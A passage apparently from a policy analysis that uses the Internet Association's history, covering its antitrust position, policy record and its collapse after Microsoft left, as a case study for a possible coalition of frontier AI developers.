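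Petitioning immunity protected the association's lobbying from antitrust liability, and there is no sign that enforcers ever challenged the association itself. Its members disagreed about antitrust, but it was not a legal obstacle to their cooperation.

At least some founders never left the older associations. Google, for instance, stayed in ITI. The Internet Association therefore gave its members additional representation that was easy to give up.

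The Internet Association's effect on policy outcomes is uncertain. It backed two measures that succeeded, net neutrality in 2015 and the consumer review law, but both had other powerful supporters. If Techdirt is right, the association had its clearest effect when its endorsement helped pass FOSTA, a law that many of its own members disliked.

The case is a warning to frontier developers that companies with similar businesses can agree for years and then divide over a new issue. It doesn't show that frontier developers would divide in the same way. The association had to satisfy both Google and companies a tiny fraction of its size, while a coalition of six developers would have no comparable group of small members. Six companies can also bargain with one another directly, which the association's 42 members could hardly do.

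A coalition with few members would still face this danger. The Internet Association continued after Yelp left in 2019, but Microsoft's departure ended it. Microsoft was as large as the companies that remained, but it had different political problems. Frontier developers already disagree about preemption and liability.
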